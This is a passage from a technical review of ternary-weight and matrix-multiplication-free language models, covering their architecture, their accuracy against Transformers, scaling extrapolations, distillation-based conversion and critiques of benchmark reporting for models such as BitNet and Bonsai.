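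The last line uses entry-by-entry products and contains no matrix. For vectors with 2,560 entries, each such product takes 2,560 multiplications, while multiplying a vector by a square matrix takes 6.6 million. Zhu and colleagues kept this line and changed the rest.

They first dropped the three matrices that act on the hidden state (W_hr, W_hf and W_cc), together with the tanh. They also dropped the reset gate, because it acted only through W_cc. The forget gate and the candidate now depend only on the current token.

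Making these matrices ternary like the others would also have avoided multiplication, but removing them has the bigger benefit of faster training. An ordinary GRU must finish token 499 before it can start token 500. Without the three matrices, a GPU can compute the gates and candidates for a whole passage at once, and only the simple update in the last line depends on the previous token.

Next they added an output gate g, an idea from an older recurrent design called LSTM, and a final matrix that mixes the entries of the output. They also passed the candidate through the SiLU function, τ(x) = xσ(x). Finally they made the four remaining matrices ternary. The finished layer updates the hidden state h exactly as the GRU does. With ⊛ for multiplication by a ternary matrix, it computes everything else as follows:

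$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(x_t \circledast W_f + b_f) \\
c_t &= \tau(x_t \circledast W_c + b_c) \\
g_t &= \sigma(x_t \circledast W_g + b_g) \\
o_t &= (g_t \odot h_t) \circledast W_o + b_o
\end{aligned}
$$

They call it the MatMul-free linear gated recurrent unit (MLGRU).

These equations leave out a lower limit on the forget gate, which Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025), in *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, write out for layer k:

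$$f'_t = \gamma_k + (1 - \gamma_k) \odot f_t$$

The training program gives each layer a share, and the shares add up to one. A layer's limit, γ, is the total of the shares up to and including its own, minus the first layer's share, so it is zero in the first layer and close to one in the last. With 24 layers and equal shares, the last layer's limit is 23/24, which raises a gate value of 0.5 to 0.979. A token's contribution to the hidden state then takes about 33 tokens to halve, compared with one token in the first layer. Early layers therefore respond mostly to nearby words, while later layers can keep information for longer.

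The MLGRU carries information between tokens. A second component, the channel mixer, works on each token separately, as the feed-forward layer does in a Transformer. It is the gated linear unit that Llama also uses, with ternary matrices:

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= x_t \circledast W_g, \qquad u_t = x_t \circledast W_u \\
p_t &= \tau(g_t) \odot u_t \\
d_t &= p_t \circledast W_d
\end{aligned}
$$

In the channel mixer, the first two matrices each expand a vector of length d to length 8d/3, one result gates the other, and the third matrix shrinks the product back to length d. The channel mixer has 8d² weights and the MLGRU has 4d².

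Shiratsuchi and colleagues later put a matrix back on the hidden state, using a sparse, random ternary matrix that stays fixed during training. They also replaced the candidate's input matrix with a random one shared by every layer, and in a second version did the same for both gates. The three shared matrices make up a quarter of a block's weights, which is consistent with the reported reduction of up to 19% in total parameters, including embeddings. They report that training took up to 9.9% less time with comparable performance. Part of the speedup comes from merging two GPU programs into one, which would also speed up the original model.

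### What is still multiplied

"MatMul-free" language models still use multiplication. In the largest model that Zhu and colleagues trained, with 2.7 billion parameters, each layer has about 79 million ternary weights. Each layer's gates and SiLU functions need about 24,000 multiplications per token, or one for every 3,300 weights. Normalisation, which squares every activation and divides by a square root, adds further operations, as do the scales in BitLinear. The sigmoid also needs an exponential.

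The name also applies only to running the model, because training it still takes ordinary matrix multiplication.

Several parts stay at higher precision. The paper lists the activations as BF16 in its main comparison but describes rounding them to 8 bits in its appendix. These can both be true if the program rounds the values but stores them in BF16. According to Shiratsuchi and colleagues, the output layer is ternary, whereas BitNet keeps it at high precision.

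Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted the 370-million-parameter model to an Intel research chip that uses integer rather than floating-point arithmetic. Their work shows which of these parts are sensitive to numerical precision. The released model computes its normalisation at 32 bits and the rest at 16. For the chip, they replaced the sigmoid with a lookup table and the inverse square root with an integer approximation.

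In a GPU simulation with 16-bit integer activations, the adapted model averaged 39.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the original. With 8-bit activations, the average fell to 38.5%. The team also had to raise a constant in the normalisation from 0.000001 to 0.001, because the chip's number format would have rounded the smaller value to zero, and this lowered the average further to 35.4%. The ternary matrices caused no loss. The team had so far run only one block of the model on the chip.

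### Accuracy against a Transformer

Zhu and colleagues compared their model with Transformer++, a 16-bit Transformer based on Llama 2, at three sizes. They trained both on the SlimPajama dataset. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MatMul-free | Transformer++ | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 15 billion | 41 | 40.3% | 41.1% | 0.8 |
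| 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 77 | 46.2% | 48.0% | 1.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 100 billion | 37 | 49.9% | 50.7% | 0.8 |

The paper concludes that the gap narrows as models grow, but the printed gap more than doubles between the first two rows before it falls. The average in the first row is also slightly wrong. The six scores printed for the smallest MatMul-free model average 40.0%, which makes the gap 1.1 points.

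The gap correlates more closely with tokens per parameter than with model size, and is largest where that ratio is highest. Three data points are too few to establish a pattern, but Vaidhya and colleagues found the same relationship in ternary Transformers.

The result for the largest model also depends on two tests, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where the model beats Transformer++. No model in the comparison scores above 36% on either test, and guessing gives 25%. On the other four tests, the matrix-multiplication-free models trail Transformer++ by an average of 1.4 points at the smallest size and about 2.2 points at both larger sizes.

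The comparison changes both the architecture and the weights, so without a 16-bit MLGRU or a ternary Transformer trained on the same text, it can't show how much of the gap comes from giving up attention and how much from coarse weights. It also includes a second MatMul-free design, a ternary version of RWKV-4, a recurrent model with a form of linear attention. At the two smaller sizes, 370 million and 1.3 billion parameters, this design scored 40.0% and 45.5%. The first score is level with the MLGRU's after correcting the average, and the second is 0.7 points lower. The design also needs exponentials and divisions, which are awkward to implement in simple hardware.

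All of these models are weak compared with well-trained small models. On the same six tests, Abreu and colleagues list a score of 51.1% for a 500-million-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, higher than both 2.7-billion-parameter models in the table. They expect the MatMul-free model to reach a similar level if trained the way Qwen was. This seems optimistic for the ternary version, since longer training tends to widen the gap between ternary and higher-precision models.

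### The projected crossover

Zhu and colleagues also plotted training loss against the number of training operations. Loss fell more steeply for the MatMul-free models than for Transformer++, and Zhu and colleagues projected that the two would be equal at about 10^23 operations, with the MatMul-free models lower beyond that. If they are right, large models could give up matrix multiplication without performing worse, and might perform better.

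The training runs ranged from about 3.3 × 10^19 to 1.6 × 10^21 operations, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens. That is a range of about 50-fold. The projected crossover is far beyond this data, at 60 times the compute of the largest run.

Because the extrapolation is so long, small errors can move the crossover a lot. Suppose each model's loss falls by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in operations. For the lines to cross at 10^23 operations, the gap in loss must shrink by about half between the smallest run and the largest. If it shrank by only a third, the crossover would move to about 4 × 10^24. The three sizes also differ in tokens per parameter, which alone could change the gap by that much. The slope also depends on which part of each training curve is fitted, since the MatMul-free models' loss drops sharply near the end of training. If ternary weights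 add even a small amount of loss that scaling can't remove, as some of the fits in the previous section allow, the lines might never cross.

The learning rates are another reason to doubt the comparison. Zhu and colleagues show a search for the best rate only for the MatMul-free model. They used rates of 0.004, 0.0025 and 0.0015 for its three sizes, but 0.0003 for Transformer++ at every size. They also cite DeepSeek's finding that ordinary language models train best at higher rates than developers usually report, so Transformer++ may have had room to improve. Their own model might also have improved, since its loss in the search kept falling as the rate rose to 0.01. Better tuning of the rates would move the crossover, but it's hard to guess in which direction.

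The paper says that training Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 70B took roughly 10^23 operations. The same estimate gives 7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 for those models, seven to eight times as many. This error makes the claim look harder to test than it is. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens would reach 10^23. The largest MatMul-free model took about 1,400 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100, so a run 60 times larger would take about 85,000 at the same efficiency, and the Transformer would need a similar run for comparison. A large AI company could easily afford both.

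The later studies discussed here are far below that scale. Abreu and colleagues reused the existing 370-million-parameter model. The largest of the low-precision state-space models described below took about 1.7 × 10^21 operations to train, nearly the same as Zhu and colleagues' largest run.

### What a fixed-size memory costs

The MLGRU needs no KV cache. The 2.7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with 2,560 entries of hidden state, so its full hidden state is 81,920 numbers however long the text is. A Transformer with the same dimensions and full-size keys and values stores 163,840 numbers for each token, twice the MLGRU model's entire hidden state.

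This saves a great deal of memory in long conversations, but it limits what the model can look up. Suppose a contract gives an account number on its first page, and a question about it comes forty pages later. The Transformer still has the keys and values for those digits, and the question's query can pick them out. A recurrent model can answer only if it has kept the digits in its hidden state, which it must do before the question shows that they are needed.

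The MLGRU's update rule makes it hard for an entry in the hidden state to both keep old information and take in new information, because the same gate controls both. With a forget gate of 0.99, only 0.004% of a token's contribution is left after 1,000 tokens. With a gate of 0.999, 37% is left, but each new token can contribute only a thousandth of its candidate value to that entry. A trained model can have some entries that change slowly and others that change quickly, but the total number of entries is fixed.

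*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a review of recurrent alternatives to attention, describes the same limit in RWKV and in state-space models such as Mamba. Both compress the past into a state of fixed size, which limits their ability to recall a specific earlier token exactly. RWKV-5 stores matrices instead of vectors in its state, so the state can hold more, but its size is still fixed.

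The size of this drawback is unknown for ternary models. Zhu and colleagues' six tests are made up of short questions, which hardly use a model's long-range memory. To save time, Shiratsuchi and colleagues trained with an even shorter context than Zhu and colleagues did.

*QMambaExtend* (Azizi et al., 2025) extended the context of quantized Mamba models from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens by recalibrating a set of scaling factors, without further training. Low-precision recurrent models can therefore process long texts, but a separate test is needed to tell whether they can still retrieve a detail from the first page, such as an account number.

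### Do recurrent models lose more from coarse weights?

There is a reason to expect that they do. In a recurrent layer, a rounding error at one token enters the hidden state and affects every later token. Ganesaraja, Panse and N (2026), in *Ternary Mamba*, write the error in the state after T tokens as:

$$e_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{A}^{\,T-t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Here ε is the new error at each token and Ā is the factor by which the state decays. Accumulated error alone doesn't show that recurrent models are more fragile, because the useful signal accumulates through the same sum. Errors in the decay factor are more serious. If a factor of 0.99 becomes 0.98, the share of a token's contribution that survives 100 tokens falls from 37% to 13%. The MLGRU is exposed to such errors because it computes its forget gates with ternary matrices.

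Most experiments on this question use Mamba-2, a state-space model that updates its hidden state much as the MLGRU does, with a decay and an input that depend on the current token. In *Bi-Mamba*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained binary-weight versions from scratch on 105 billion tokens, using Llama 2 7B as a teacher. The table compares the binary models' average accuracy on seven tests with that of the ordinary Mamba-2 models, before and after rounding to 3 bits with SqueezeLLM, a post-training method.

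| Parameters | 16-bit Mamba-2 | Rounded to 3 bits | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 52.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 55.8% | 53.9% | 48.4% |
| 2.7 billion | 59.6% | 57.7% | 50.6% |

The binary models are 7.2 to 9.0 points behind the 16-bit ones, with the widest gap at the largest size, although the abstract calls them comparable. That claim fits perplexity better, since the binary models have lower perplexity on C4. But they trained on different text and use Llama's tokenizer, which makes the perplexity numbers hard to compare.

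In the 3-bit column, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scores 53.9% and takes up roughly 0.6 GB, while the 2.7-billion-parameter binary model scores 50.6% and takes up 0.55 GB. Part of this difference must come from training, because the 16-bit models had seen about three times as much text before they were rounded. Even so, a developer who wants a small Mamba model today would do better to round an existing one to 3 bits.

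Ganesaraja and colleagues converted the large input and output matrices of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, which hold 86% of its parameters, to ternary weights. They kept the numbers that control the state's decay at 16 bits, along with the embeddings, the output layer, the normalisation and a small convolution. Rounding the weights without training made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 13 million. They then trained the ternary model on 102 million tokens with the original model as a teacher, which took four hours on one GPU. After training, it averaged 48.1% on seven tests, compared with 55.5% for the original, and its perplexity on C4 was 24% higher.

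This is far less training than the 10 billion tokens that Huang and colleagues used to convert Llama models, so a large loss is unsurprising. Perplexity was still falling after 307 million tokens. Ganesaraja and colleagues note that, by simple extrapolation, it would match the original model's between 1 and 10 billion tokens, but they warn that the extrapolation rests on only four data points. Another reason for caution is that when Liu and colleagues converted Transformers to 2 bits or fewer, accuracy levelled off below the original's.

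One of their findings is relevant to the disagreement between Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues about learned scales. When training adjusted the scale of each group of weights, the share of zeros grew to 90%. A larger scale reduced the loss in the short term, but it also widened the range of weights rounded to zero, so more weights became zero and the model lost capacity. Recalculating the scale from the average weight at every step kept the share at about 26%, because when more weights are small, the average falls and the range narrows again.

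Veldanda compared the two architectures more directly in experiments with models of about 60,000 parameters, whose Transformer results appeared earlier. He was checking a claim about Atome-LM, a ternary model for microcontrollers. Each of its blocks contains a convolution, a state-space layer and a sparse form of attention, and a small router mixes their outputs for every token. Atome-LM's developers had reported a perplexity 22% lower than that of a 32-bit Transformer with the same number of parameters, and attributed the improvement to the architecture.

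That result depended on the Transformer's shape. After 16 million bytes of training text, Atome-LM's ternary version had a loss 21% lower than the worst-shaped ternary Transformer, but only 4% lower than the best-shaped one, which was within the noise. The best shape also changed with the amount of training text. The Transformer with one wide layer was the best after 16 million bytes, but the worst of the three that Veldanda trained on 130 million.

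After the longer training, Atome-LM beat all three Transformers. But a plain recurrent model with gates and no router did better than Atome-LM at 32 bits and matched it with ternary weights, so the router was not needed for the advantage over the Transformers.

This recurrent model also lost the most from ternary weights:

| Model, after 130 million bytes | Loss, 32-bit | Loss, ternary | Increase |
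|---|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent model | 1.516 | 1.942 | 28.1% |
| Atome-LM | 1.668 | 1.993 | 19.5% |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 2.195 | 2.311 | 5.3% |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 2.143 | 2.328 | 8.6% |

Longer training reduced the Transformers' penalties but not those of the other two models. This appears to be the clearest evidence that recurrent models suffer more from coarse weights, though Veldanda lists several other explanations. His Transformers kept a larger share of their parameters at 32 bits, mostly in a table of token positions. The other two models lack this table and kept only about 2% of their parameters at 32 bits. The untuned learning rate may also have hurt some architectures more than others. The recurrent models had reached a much lower loss, so they may have had more fine detail to lose. After 16 million bytes, when Atome-LM and the best Transformer had similar losses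 at 32 bits, their penalties were also similar.

Despite its large penalty, the ternary recurrent model still predicted text better than any of the 32-bit Transformers. The MLGRU has not done this at any size, but the test favoured the ternary recurrent model. The task was to predict children's stories one byte at a time, where nearby letters matter most and a long memory hardly helps. Veldanda did not rerun the developers' second comparison, in which an Atome-LM with 944,000 parameters did worse than a Transformer, because it would have needed about a hundred times more computing than his laptop could provide.

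## How capable are the ternary models released so far?

The most capable ternary models with published scores are conversions of 16-bit models. PrismML announced the latest in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* (November 2026). It is a conversion of Qwen3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, and scores within a few points of the original on most of the programming tests PrismML reports. The strongest model whose developers document that it was trained with ternary weights from the start, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, has 2 billion parameters and is far weaker.

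### The best-documented native model

Microsoft Research trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T from random weights on 4 trillion tokens, about 2,000 per parameter. It then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and hold conversations. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* compares it with five 16-bit models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, all tested with the same public pipeline. The table shows three of those five.

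| | BitNet 2B4T | Qwen2.5 1.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 18 trillion | 11 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Average of 16 tests | 54.2 | 55.2 | 48.7 | 44.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 71.9 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 38.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 43.4 | 53.0 | 17.6 | 23.0 |
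| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 38.4 | 50.6 | 28.0 | 31.1 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53.2 | 60.3 | 49.2 | 45.6 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 33.6 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 37.6 |

BitNet nearly matches Qwen2.5 on average and took less than a third as many operations to train. Its weak points are code, harder mathematics and knowledge. On TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the fact itself, it beats only one of the five 16-bit models. One would expect this weakness from Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiments, in which small ternary models stored about a quarter as many facts as 16-bit ones.

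This result is better than the scaling laws suggested. Vaidhya and colleagues' formulas, extrapolated to 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, predict a loss 0.29 higher for the ternary model than for a 16-bit model of the same size and training, or a perplexity about a third higher. But the BitNet team did not train a matching 16-bit model. BitNet has a third more parameters than Qwen2.5 1.5B, and its training data included synthetic mathematics problems, which may explain its high GSM8K score. A 16-bit model trained on the same text might have beaten both.

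Outside evidence supports at least one of these scores. In Sahai and colleagues' experiments, BitNet 2B4T matched the GSM8K score its developers had reported before it was exported, although Sahai's team had first fine-tuned it on that kind of problem. Falcon-E did about as well with only 1 billion parameters.

### Turning a 16-bit model into a ternary one

Developers who convert an existing model to ternary weights usually train it by distillation. A copy of the model with ternary weights (the "student") learns to imitate the original 16-bit model (the "teacher").

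Ordinary training gives the student one correct next token at each position. Distillation gives it the teacher's probability for every possible token. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 80%, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. A common measure of the difference, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, is:

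$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The loss here is 0.19, and it would be zero if the student's probabilities equaled the teacher's. The student learns from this one position roughly how much more plausible a mistake Sydney is than Melbourne. Ordinary text doesn't contain this information, so distillation can restore a damaged model with less text.

The method is older than BitNet. *TernaryBERT* (2020) describes it for a model that analyses text. The training loop is the same as in native ternary training, including the latent weights, but it adds a distillation loss and starts from much better initial weights.

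In *BitNet Distillation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine three techniques to convert models to ternary weights for specific tasks. They add BitNet's normalisation steps and continue general pre-training for a while before teaching the task. During fine-tuning, they also train the student to imitate the teacher's attention patterns, which are the ways the teacher relates tokens to each other.

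The general pre-training addresses a problem with fine-tuning 16-bit models directly into ternary ones. When Wu and colleagues did this, the gap to the 16-bit versions stayed the same or widened as the models grew. Huang and colleagues' Llama conversions also lost more at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion. With all three techniques, Wu and colleagues report scores comparable to 16-bit fine-tuning at every size they tried. However, a model trained for one task may keep its accuracy on that task but lose a good deal on others.

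### Where each model came from

PrismML (2026) released its first Ternary Bonsai models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, in April 2026 without naming a base model. In July it released a conversion of Qwen3.6 27B, described in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* and in more detail in the model card, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*. Bonsai 2, from September, used the newer Qwen3.8 27B, according to *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, and Bonsai 2.5 is an upgrade of Bonsai 2. Unlike BitNet, all of these models also use ternary weights for the embeddings and output layer. Every group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale, which brings the first 27-billion-parameter model to 1.71 bits per weight.

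OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, trained its BitCPM-CANN models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The model card, OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B*, gives the scores and describes the training as "native", but this could refer to the Ascend software rather than the starting weights. OpenBMB also released the latent weights for developers, in *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized*, so others can continue the training. Rounding slowed training by about 5%, which fits the earlier conclusion that ternary weights save no arithmetic during training.

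DeepGrove's Maple-Preview is a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are used per token. *Maple-Preview-oQ8e*, txgsync's 8-bit repackaging of the model, reproduces DeepGrove's description. DeepGrove names no base model and says it designed the architecture for small devices from the start, so native training seems likely. It also warns that the preview had little training for multi-step tasks with tools.

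The British company Literal Labs trained Whittle 9B from Qwen3.5 9B on a national supercomputer. The company claims that Whittle retains 97% of the original model's performance, as reported in Business Matters' *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle* (2026).

| Model | Starting point | Tokens of ternary training | Parts at higher precision | Who measured the scores |
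|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | random weights | 4 trillion | embeddings | Microsoft Research; one test by Sahai and colleagues |
| BitCPM-CANN, 0.5 to 8 billion | unclear from the model card | not in the model card | not in the model card | OpenBMB |
| Ternary Bonsai, 1.7 to 8 billion | not named at release | not given at release | group scales | PrismML |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | Qwen3.6 27B | not in the model card | group scales, normalisation; vision part at 4 bits | PrismML |
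| Bonsai 2 and 2.5, 27 billion | Qwen3.8 27B | not in the announcements | group scales | PrismML |
| Maple-Preview, 20 billion | no base model named | not in the description | not in the description | DeepGrove |
| Whittle 9B | Qwen3.5 9B | not reported | little, judging by its size of 2 GB | Literal Labs |

Only BitNet has both a clear starting point and a token count. The models' developers ran nearly all the tests themselves. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* attributes that model's scores to PrismML's own evaluation.

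### What a good conversion proves

Bonsai shows that 27 billion ternary weights can retain most of the capability of Qwen's 16-bit weights, so three values per weight are enough for a capable model. It doesn't show that ternary training could have produced those weights without Qwen.

The difference is mostly a matter of training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 18 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.8 27B, training that model took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, 60 times as many as BitNet 2B4T. Converting the model on 100 billion tokens, ten times what Huang and colleagues used for Llama, would add less than 1%, so almost all of the training would have been done at 16 bits.

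The scaling laws discussed earlier disagree about whether a ternary model learns as much per token as a 16-bit model over a long training run. Converting an existing model skips that run, so it can't settle the question. To test this, someone would have to train a ternary model with tens of billions of parameters from random weights, at about the cost of training the original Qwen, and compare it with a 16-bit model trained on the same text.

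Even if DeepGrove confirmed native training, Maple-Preview would be only a partial substitute. It has 1 billion active parameters, so it needs about as many training operations per token as an ordinary model of that size. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, close to the total for BitNet 2B4T. It would show that ternary weights work in a model with many experts, but would provide much less evidence about long, compute-intensive training runs.

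### How a high average hides losses

Developers usually summarise a conversion by its retention, the ternary model's average score divided by that of the 16-bit original. OpenBMB reports retention of 95.7% to 97.2% for its three larger models, compared with its 16-bit MiniCPM4 models on 11 tests. The percentages are calculated correctly from the individual scores, but they are a poor guide to what a user would notice.

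Retention figures are misleading partly because they give a model credit for guessing. WinoGrande offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%. The 3-billion-parameter MiniCPM4 scores 58.4% and the ternary version 53.0%, which counts as 91% retention, but the margin over guessing falls from 8.4 points to 3.0.

When scores are high, losing a few points can mean many more mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter model drops from 91.5% to 85.8% on GSM8K. It keeps 94% of its score, but its share of wrong answers rises by two-thirds. The model loses only 1.4 to 2.1 points on each of the five commonsense and simple science tests, but about 6 on GSM8K and on BBH (a collection of reasoning puzzles) and 7.3 on MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU).

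Averages can also make a conversion look worse than it is. The smallest BitCPM-CANN model retains 90.1%, partly because its score on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions falls from 62.3% to 43.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably now gives one answer too often. Leaving that test out raises retention to 92.3%.

The choice of tests matters more than any of this, as Bonsai 2 shows. PrismML reported an average of 83.9 over 20 tests, compared with 85.4 for Qwen3.8 27B, and called the 98.2% retention practically "lossless". It also stated that the model kept much of the original's performance on coding agents and other long tasks. Two months later, PrismML published these scores alongside those of its replacement:

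| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE (harder software tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working from a command line) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (operating simulated apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench (customer service with tools) | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| BigCodeBench (writing single programs) | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
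| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Bonsai 2 retains 75% of the original model's performance on these seven tests. It solved none of the DeepSWE tasks and little more than half as many AppWorld tasks as the original, although it was nearly lossless in the September results.

The 20 earlier tests consisted mostly of questions with one answer. They included four in mathematics, on which both models averaged about 97%, and only two that involved tools. A coding agent may take dozens of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 98% per step, the figure is 36%. (Bonsai 2 held up well on τ³-Bench, so the number of steps isn't the whole story.)

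The coding results are also hard to reconcile. In September, Bonsai 2 averaged 0.6 points below Qwen on four coding tests. In the later table, it is about 4 points behind on each of two of those tests. Either it beat Qwen on the other two by nearly 6 points combined, or PrismML changed how it ran the tests.

PrismML had itself warned against judging models by their average scores. In the model card for the first 27-billion-parameter version, it noted that a rival 2-bit build of Qwen scored 88.9% on MMLU-Redux but only 57.5% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and argued that casual testing would miss this weakness. It also acknowledged that long coding tasks were not yet a strong target for its own model.

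Retention rose from 95% for the first 27-billion-parameter model to 98% for Bonsai 2, but this comparison isn't like-for-like either, because PrismML added some tests and dropped two on which the first model had done badly. That model had scored 11 points below the original on MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, and 7 points below it on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. Without those two tests, its retention would have been 95.5% instead of 94.6%. Most of the gain may therefore be real, though the effect of the added tests is unknown.

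Bonsai 2.5 recovered most of the losses without using more memory. This suggests that the ternary weights could hold the missing skills and that the earlier training hadn't covered them well enough. PrismML also says it fixed excessive thinking and repetitive loops, which might explain the score of zero on DeepSWE. The Terminal-Bench score is still 10.7 points below the original model's. Bonsai 2.5 now retains 95% of the original's performance over the seven tests, but developers tend to improve what they measure, so results on unfamiliar long tasks would be more convincing.

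### Against 4-bit versions of the same model

PrismML published a comparison of its ternary model with ordinary 4-bit rounding. The table shows its averages over 15 tests for versions of Qwen3.6 27B. The ternary model takes 5.9 GB at the theoretical minimum and about 7.2 GB in the format PrismML distributes.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Bits per weight | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 54 GB | 85.1 |
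| "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB (7.2 GB distributed) | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

On this evidence, the 4-bit version is the better choice for anyone with enough memory to run it, because it loses practically nothing. For people who can't fit it, the ternary Bonsai model is an advance, since it scores almost 8 points more than the 2-bit version and uses less memory. A table of results on long coding tasks that included the 4-bit version would be even more useful, because Bonsai 2 turned out to be weak on those tasks.

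Someone with 7 GB of available memory could instead run a smaller model at 4 bits. Qwen3.5 9B takes 18.4 GB at 16 bits, so it would need about 6 GB at 5.2 bits per weight. The claim that ternary weights make the best use of a small memory depends on a comparison with this smaller model, which PrismML's table doesn't include.

PrismML instead ranks models by "intelligence density", a score computed from the average error rate and divided by the size in gigabytes:

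$$D = \frac{-\log_2(1 - \text{score}/100)}{\text{size in GB}}$$

The 1-bit Bonsai has the highest density in PrismML's table at 0.53, followed by the ternary version at 0.40. But dividing by size rewards small models even if they are useless. A half-gigabyte model that scored 25% by guessing at four-choice questions would have a density of 0.83, higher than any model in the table. The ternary model's density is based on its theoretical size of 5.9 GB. With the distributed size of 7.2 GB, it would be 0.33.

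BitNet's comparison with 4-bit models has a different weakness, which is that it covers only three of the 16 tests. On those three, BitNet averages 55.0, and two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B average 52.2 and 51.2. BitNet beats even the 16-bit Qwen on GSM8K and IFEval (following instructions), but both 4-bit versions are more than 4 points ahead of BitNet on MMLU. BitNet also uses less memory, 0.4 GB against 0.7 GB without embeddings, so the result is still good for a ternary model.

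### Recall, long documents, other languages and safety

Most of the knowledge tests in PrismML's tables are multiple choice, which makes them poor tests of recall. Even so, the first 27-billion-parameter Bonsai made nearly twice as many errors as Qwen on MMLU-Redux, 12.0% against 6.6%. The BitNet team tested two early ternary conversions on TriviaQA. The converted Llama 3 8B scored 19.8% and the converted Falcon3 7B scored 0.0%. The Falcon model scored 42.8% on MMLU, so it almost certainly had some knowledge. It may have scored zero on TriviaQA because it didn't answer in the expected format.

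Less is known about how well these models handle long documents. PrismML advertises a context of 262,000 tokens for its 27-billion-parameter models, but a model can accept more text than it can reason over well. Bonsai 2's tests include AA-LCR, which asks questions about long documents. In its announcement, PrismML reports the AA-LCR score only as part of an average with two short-question tests, MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond. That average fell by 2.7 points. If the other two scores did not change, the AA-LCR score fell by about 8 points.

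Two of OpenBMB's tests, CMMLU and C-Eval, use Chinese exam questions. The 1-billion-parameter model loses more than 7 points on each, while its score on the English MMLU doesn't change. These two tests account for 70% of the model's total loss, a concentration that its overall retention of 97.1% doesn't show. At 8 billion parameters, English knowledge declines more than Chinese, so ternary weights don't seem to damage one language in particular. The mix of text in the ternary training may determine which language loses more, and languages with less training text than Chinese could be at greater risk.

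None of the score tables from Microsoft, OpenBMB or PrismML includes a test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Converting a model to ternary weights could weaken its refusals, because the original developers teach them late in training, with a small share of the data, and the conversion then changes weights throughout the network. If the conversion's training text contains few dangerous requests, it won't correct the damage. A similar lack of relevant training text is probably why Bonsai 2 got worse as a coding agent. Refusals could also survive, since a student model that imitates its teacher closely should learn to refuse as well. A developer could check by giving the original and converted models the same harmful requests.

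### How far behind the strongest models?

A retention figure compares a ternary model with its base model, and Qwen3.8 27B is not large by current standards. K2-Horizon, one of the open models that developers already distribute at 4 bits, has 375 billion parameters, 14 times as many. Qwen3.8 itself fails about 70% of the DeepSWE tasks, and a ternary copy usually does slightly worse.

In PrismML's plan for using Bonsai, the local model handles routine and private work and passes the hardest steps to frontier models in the cloud. PrismML's tables compare Bonsai with its base models and other models of similar size, so they don't measure the gap between Bonsai and the best closed models.

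Conversion makes this gap fairly easy to reduce, at least for open models. PrismML moved to a better base model within about two months, and its method is not specific to models with 27 billion parameters. It is less clear whether larger models tolerate the rounding better. OpenBMB's smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost more performance than the others, but retention did not improve between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Retention did not improve with size in Wu and colleagues' direct fine-tuning either. Only the owners of closed models can convert them, because this kind of conversion needs the original weights.

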